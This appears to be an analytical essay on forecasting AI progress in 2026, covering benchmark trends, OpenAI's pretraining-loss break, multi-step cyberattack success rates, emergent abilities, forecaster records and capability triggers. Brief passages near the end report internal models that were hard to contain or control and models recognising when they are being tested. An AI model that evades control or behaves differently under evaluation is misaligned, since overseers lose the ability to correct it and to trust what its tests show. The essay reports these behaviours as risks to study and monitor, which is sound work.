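The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering, according to Epoch AI. Models without this kind of reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record of 169, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had set. At the usual rate, that rise would take

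5 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3 months

Whether Fable 5.2's advance was also a jump depends on how soon it came after GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Epoch's trend data include models from as late as August but not GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6 Astra probably came out at most about three months earlier. If so, Fable 5.2 made four months of progress in about three months or less, which puts it at least about a month ahead of the trend.

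Measured over a longer period, the index was further ahead of its earlier trend. The last firmly dated record in the trend data is 162.5, set by Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. The index rose another 11.5 points in the five months to November. At the old rate that would have taken about ten months, so the index was about five months ahead.

These figures are imprecise. Epoch's 90% interval for a recent model extends about three points either side of its score. If the errors are independent, the interval for the difference between two models extends about four points either side, so a five-point gap only just exceeds the margin of error. Scores also seem to change when Epoch re-estimates the index. The trend data put Claude Opus 4.5 at about 150, while Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page gives it 152 and lists the best score for any model as 173, not 174. A two-point revision equals nearly two months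 of progress.

On 17 November, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2, which makes it less likely that Fable's result was a fluke. But a few months of records aren't enough to establish whether the trend itself has changed, as it has before. Epoch AI found that capability growth sped up by 90% in April 2024. After two years, a forecaster still extending the old trend would have been almost a year behind.

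Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of the four measures it checked, at about the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was WeirdML V2, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not been training models for those conditions, which may be why progress on that test continued on its earlier trend.

### The sharper break in pretraining loss

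Another measure of progress changed far more abruptly in 2026. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. Only afterwards do they use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems. "Pretraining loss" measures how badly the model predicts after the first stage:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

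In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and a recent model had about 0.76. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability that the models gave to the right token rose from 37% to 47%.

Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these data for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* plots the losses of 13 OpenAI models against their release dates. All the losses were measured on the same set of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. The paper fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 per year before that month and by 0.156 per year after it, about seven times as fast.

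Nine months at the new rate lowers the loss by 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. On this measure OpenAI was over four years ahead of its own trend by November, while the Epoch index was a few months ahead of its trend.

The sevenfold figure depends on how one draws the lines. The Swedish news site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026) reports that METR's range is four to ten times, and that neither the Epoch index nor METR's own index shows a break at that point.

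The main reason for the mismatch is probably that loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to Pachocki on behalf of Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, lists some of Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index:

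| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. METR researchers hypothesised on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, and that OpenAI's progress therefore came from different sources at different times.

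The break may also have a fairly ordinary explanation. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI similarly credits mostly long-term research and investment in computing, and to a smaller extent AI's help with the research. Anthropic's loss also fits this explanation, since it kept falling before 2026 and its fall has sped up less clearly since. If OpenAI was catching up, its progress should slow once it has used up the backlog of research.

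Measurement may explain part of the break. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test set is small. Although the figures are good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved suddenly, they give little reason to think that AI in general is now advancing seven times as fast.

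### How steady progress becomes an abrupt ability

Even a perfect forecast of general ability would not tell a defender when a model will be able to carry out a whole cyberattack. Such a task has many steps, and one failure can spoil the attempt. If the steps are independent and equally hard, then

chance of completing the task = (chance of completing one step)^(number of steps)

A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes a 20-step task in only 12% of attempts. At 99% per step, it completes 82%. Suppose that the failure rate per step halves every six months (an invented pace):

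| Month | Failure rate per step | Chance of completing 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% |
| 6 | 10% | 12% |
| 12 | 5% | 36% |
| 18 | 2.5% | 60% |
| 24 | 1.25% | 78% |

The model changes in no unusual way in the first year, yet its success rate on the task rises from almost zero to one in three. One version of Mythos finished AISI's 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, and a later version finished it in six of ten. By this formula, their success rates per step would have differed only slightly, at about 96% and 98%.

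A company could get the same effect as a better model by improving the software around an old one. If a model that completes each step 90% of the time can notice a failure and retry once, its success rate per step rises to 99% (1 − 0.1²), and its chance of finishing all 20 steps rises from 12% to 82%. An attacker who sets off an alarm at the first failure doesn't get the second try, which is another reason for defenders to monitor their networks.

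Data from inside OpenAI suggest that the formula, and so the table, exaggerates how steeply success rates fall as tasks get longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026 its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If each hour added another set of independent steps, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, and October's 46% would fall to 21% rather than 35%. The agents probably recover from some of their mistakes, and some failures may come from a task being too hard rather than too long.

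### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did about as well as guessing and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models' results. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. If only a completely correct answer earns a mark, a model that gets most of a sum right scores the same as one that gets it all wrong. When they gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the improvement from smaller to larger models looked smooth.

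For a defender, both sides were partly right. Partial credit can reveal progress long before a model completes a task, so a forecaster should measure success on each step as well as on the whole task. But an intruder who completes only the first 19 of 20 steps doesn't get the data, so the harm can still arrive suddenly.

Later researchers tried to predict when an ability would appear. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier. They used the results to predict when models without the extra training would acquire it. In some cases they could do this for models trained with up to four times as much computing power. If a company increases its training computation fourfold each year, that gives about a year of warning. However, the method works only for tasks that someone has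 already thought of.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on some tasks models do no better than guessing until their pretraining loss falls below a certain level, whatever their size. Pachocki made a similar but broader argument in 2026. GPT-4, at a loss of about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, and below 0.8 OpenAI's models became very strong in cybersecurity and mathematics. When the company upgraded to a model at about 0.76, open mathematical problems began to be solved one after another. Pachocki expects further major abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

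That forecast at least implies a date. Getting from 0.76 to that range would take about five or six months at the recent rate, or roughly three to four years at the old one. However, Pachocki matched the past abilities to their loss levels after those abilities had appeared. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the curve.

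### Did anyone foresee Mythos?

Anthropic attributed the hacking skill of Mythos to general gains in coding and reasoning, so that skill is a good test of whether forecasters can anticipate an ability that training did not aim for. At least one forecast got the mechanism right. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, described an AI agent in late 2025 whose training in coding and web browsing had also made it a good hacker. The real events came a few months later. AISI's trend in hacking ability was also rising steeply by February 2026, though Mythos then exceeded it.

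The general measures gave much less warning. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus noted that Mythos was not far off the trend on the Epoch index, citing outside estimates because Epoch had not published a score. Marcus meant this as reassurance, but a defender could find it worrying, since a model close to the general trend had alarmed banks and software companies.

An attentive reader in early 2026 had good reason to expect that AI would soon be much better at hacking. Predicting that a model would arrive in April and find thousands of serious flaws would have been much harder. If they had believed it, the general forecast would have given most defenders enough reason to hire people to handle more bug reports.

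### Forecasters' records in 2025 and 2026

The forecasts with the clearest records concern METR's "time horizon", which is how long a human programmer needs for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's best-known estimate in 2025 was that the time horizon doubled every seven months. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that four leading models of that year, from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, each reached the predicted time horizon one to three months early. An early-2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027.

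| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? | Christiano under 8%, Yudkowsky over 16% (2022) | Yes, in July 2025 |
| How fast will task length grow? | Doubling every 7 months (METR, 2025) | Leading models of 2025 were 1 to 3 months early |
| Will that growth slow? | Probably, in 2026 or 2027 (early 2026) | Not clearly by spring 2026 |
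| How much will AI speed up AI research in 2026? | 1.15 to 1.3 times (Ryan Greenblatt) | Progress at Anthropic about twice as fast, mostly because of AI |
| How long a real research task can AI do reliably? | Rapid growth (*AI 2027* and similar extrapolations) | Much slower growth inside OpenAI, June to October 2026 |
| When will AI do 99% of AI research? | About 2032 (Thomas Kwa of METR, February 2026) | Still open |

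The Olympiad result slightly favours Yudkowsky, who expected more abrupt progress than Christiano. Yudkowsky had given it a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so someone who had trusted them equally should afterwards have trusted Yudkowsky about twice as much.

Greenblatt's forecast was more clearly wrong. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. METR's range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI supplied just over half of the extra speed, it alone made progress about 1.5 times as fast, which is closer to the forecast but still above it.

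The longest forecast in the table, 2032, may already need revising. It comes from a deliberately simple model with eight parameters, listed among METR's *Notes*. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation of the Anthropic findings would put full automation less than a year away, but adds that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could appear. The two forecasts were made within nine months of each other and differ by about five years.

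In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's internal data at an 80% success rate to argue that forecasters have overestimated what AI can do in real workplaces, where tasks are messier than in tests. Mowshowitz describes progress as several months ahead of *AI 2027*. They can both be right, because Naam is looking at how long AI can work reliably and Mowshowitz at how fast research is speeding up.

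The choice of success rate makes a large difference. If failures strike at a steady rate during a task, then

task length at 80% success ≈ 0.32 × task length at 50% success

A model with a 12-hour time horizon at a 50% success rate would have a horizon of under four hours at 80%. Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar, which is true for an employer. But even a 5% success rate could be enough for a criminal who can run a thousand cheap attempts, while a government planning a disarming nuclear strike would need a rate very close to 100%. Forecasters should therefore specify who will use the AI when they predict its ability.

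The measurements have also become too rough to settle some of these arguments. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, could do 12-hour tasks, twice the record set two months earlier. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval around this estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR staff were still struggling with this in November, as the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) shows.

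An error in the growth rate has little effect on a forecast at first, but the effect becomes very large as it compounds. A doubling time of seven months gives growth of 3.3 times after one year and 10.8 times after two, while a doubling time of 3.5 months gives 10.8 times and 116 times. Defenders who need 36 months to respond therefore can't rely on either forecast, though both are adequate for those who can respond within a few months.

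These records probably exaggerate how bad forecasters are, since people write about surprising misses more often than about roughly correct forecasts. But most of the clear misses in the table were underestimates of progress. A defender who must pick a single date should probably choose one somewhat earlier than the forecasters' central estimate, particularly for abilities that an attacker could use even at a low success rate.

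### What a rival can hide

All these forecasts rely on models that someone outside the company has been able to test. For a rival's secret model, however, most of the evidence is about what goes into building it.

Large data centres are hard to hide. Satellites can photograph the buildings and cooling equipment, and power companies and chip suppliers know what they have sold. From this, analysts can estimate how many calculations a rival could perform. They can't see how well it uses them:

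effective computing power = calculations × efficiency of the algorithms

Suppose, using invented numbers, that analysts know the number of calculations to within 20%, but the rival's algorithms could be anywhere from as good as the public ones to ten times better. Their estimate of the rival's effective computing power would then be uncertain by more than a factor of ten, and better satellite pictures would hardly narrow that range.

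According to IT之家's account of Kaplan's post, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and many took far fewer. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses 10²⁶ as its threshold for covering a model. An observer who watched only for training runs above that size would have missed most of the year's models from one of the two leading companies. Counting chips is better for ruling out secret training runs, because a country without the computing power for a very large run probably hasn't done one, unless it has rented or stolen capacity abroad.

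A sudden stop in publication can reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin. The same reasoning is weaker for AI, because companies already keep their best methods from competitors. A lack of publications could mean a breakthrough, an ordinary commercial secret, or no new results.

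Job advertisements and staff moves show what a laboratory is working on, but not how well the work is going. Leaks can be more specific, though an outsider often can't tell a leak from a boast. Financial documents are more reliable, since a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors, but government laboratories don't file prospectuses. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's stock-market filing disclosed on 26 October that training of its next model was delayed, more than a month before Dario Amodei announced the delay. The article also says that nobody outside the company can check the dates.

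A rise in companies' reported use of AI may be an early sign of faster research. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, at list prices, 62% more than in September. But heavy use is also an expense and may not speed up research, and OpenAI chooses which figures to publish.

Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have much stronger internal models. These models have been hard to contain or control in the companies' own tests, and one of them is among the losses of control that OpenAI has published. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could still claim that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, but that this claim fails when Anthropic's internal models are included.

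For a company that eventually releases its models, outsiders can make a rough correction:

hidden lead in points ≈ points gained per year × years between finishing a model and releasing it

Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June. At 14 points a year, a four-month delay hides about five points of progress, and at twice that pace about nine. Analysts can therefore assume that each leading company usually has models some months ahead of those it sells. That assumption fails when a company or a state stops releasing its best models. The hidden lead then grows every month, and after a year at the ordinary pace it would be about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and the best public models of the following summer.

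METR staff were given unusual access to Anthropic and spent months examining how much AI was speeding up research there. They could state their main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. They also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. If people who have seen the data are this uncertain, intelligence analysts studying a rival's laboratory from outside will be more so, and when they have to guess, they may make mistakes like those in past estimates of Soviet bombs and missiles.

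Even a developer may not know everything its own model can do. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that tests could miss dangerous abilities because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. METR researchers found in November that recent models had become better at distinguishing tests of their behaviour from tests of their skill, often because the setting looked fake.

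### Agreeing on triggers before the alarm

A forecast helps a defender only if it changes what somebody does. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act too early, they may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first. One way to reduce the dilemma is to agree in advance which results will trigger which responses, so that nobody has to argue the case from scratch during a crisis. The request for MRAPs went unprocessed for more than a year partly because no rule required anyone to act on it.

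Pachocki proposes something like this for AI companies. They would agree on a limit, defined by pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Companies can be compared this way if they use the same test. Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data and got 0.819, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol.

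Kaplan supports shared measures but thinks loss would make a poor limit by itself. A loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was much more capable. Companies could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, or use the waiting time to find better training methods. Kaplan would add tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors based at the companies. This combination is much harder to get around than a single number, though it is also more difficult to negotiate.

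It matters who decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because a company judging its own model has an obvious reason to read the evidence differently from an outsider. After reading the assessment of Anthropic and the company's safety policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic appeared to have already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research.

Defenders can use the same measurements without waiting for a treaty. In the 20-step example, suppose a hospital network considers itself in serious danger once a model completes half of its attempts, which takes a failure rate of about 3.4% per step. If the network starts preparing when models first complete 12% of attempts, it has about nine months. If it tracks the individual steps and starts when their failure rate falls to 20%, it has about fifteen months, although at that point the complete attack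 almost never works. To gain the extra six months, the network needs only better testing and the willingness to act on a result that looks harmless.

An early trigger will also produce more false alarms. Suppose that testers examine 200 models, of which ten are really dangerous. The test catches nine of the ten, and wrongly flags 19 of the 190 safe ones, or 10%. Of its 28 alarms, 19 are false. If each unanswered danger causes a loss of 100, and each response costs c and prevents the whole loss, then

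total cost with the trigger = 28 × c + 100

total cost without it = 10 × 100 = 1,000

With these invented numbers, the trigger is worth having if each response costs less than about 32, even though two-thirds of the alarms are false. The total cost falls to 240 if each response costs 5, but rises to 1,220 if each costs 40, at which point the defenders would do better to ignore the test.

Cheap responses should therefore have earlier triggers than expensive ones. Checking backups, giving maintainers more help and letting trusted defenders try a new model are fairly cheap, and most of that work is useful even if the alarm is false. Taking a bank's systems offline or stopping a company's training run should require stronger evidence, preferably from more than one kind of test.

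The calculation leaves out two risks that are hard to quantify. People who have responded to 19 false alarms may be slow to respond to the next one. A rival may also react to the response, and this risk is small if defenders patch more software but grave if they sabotage data centres.
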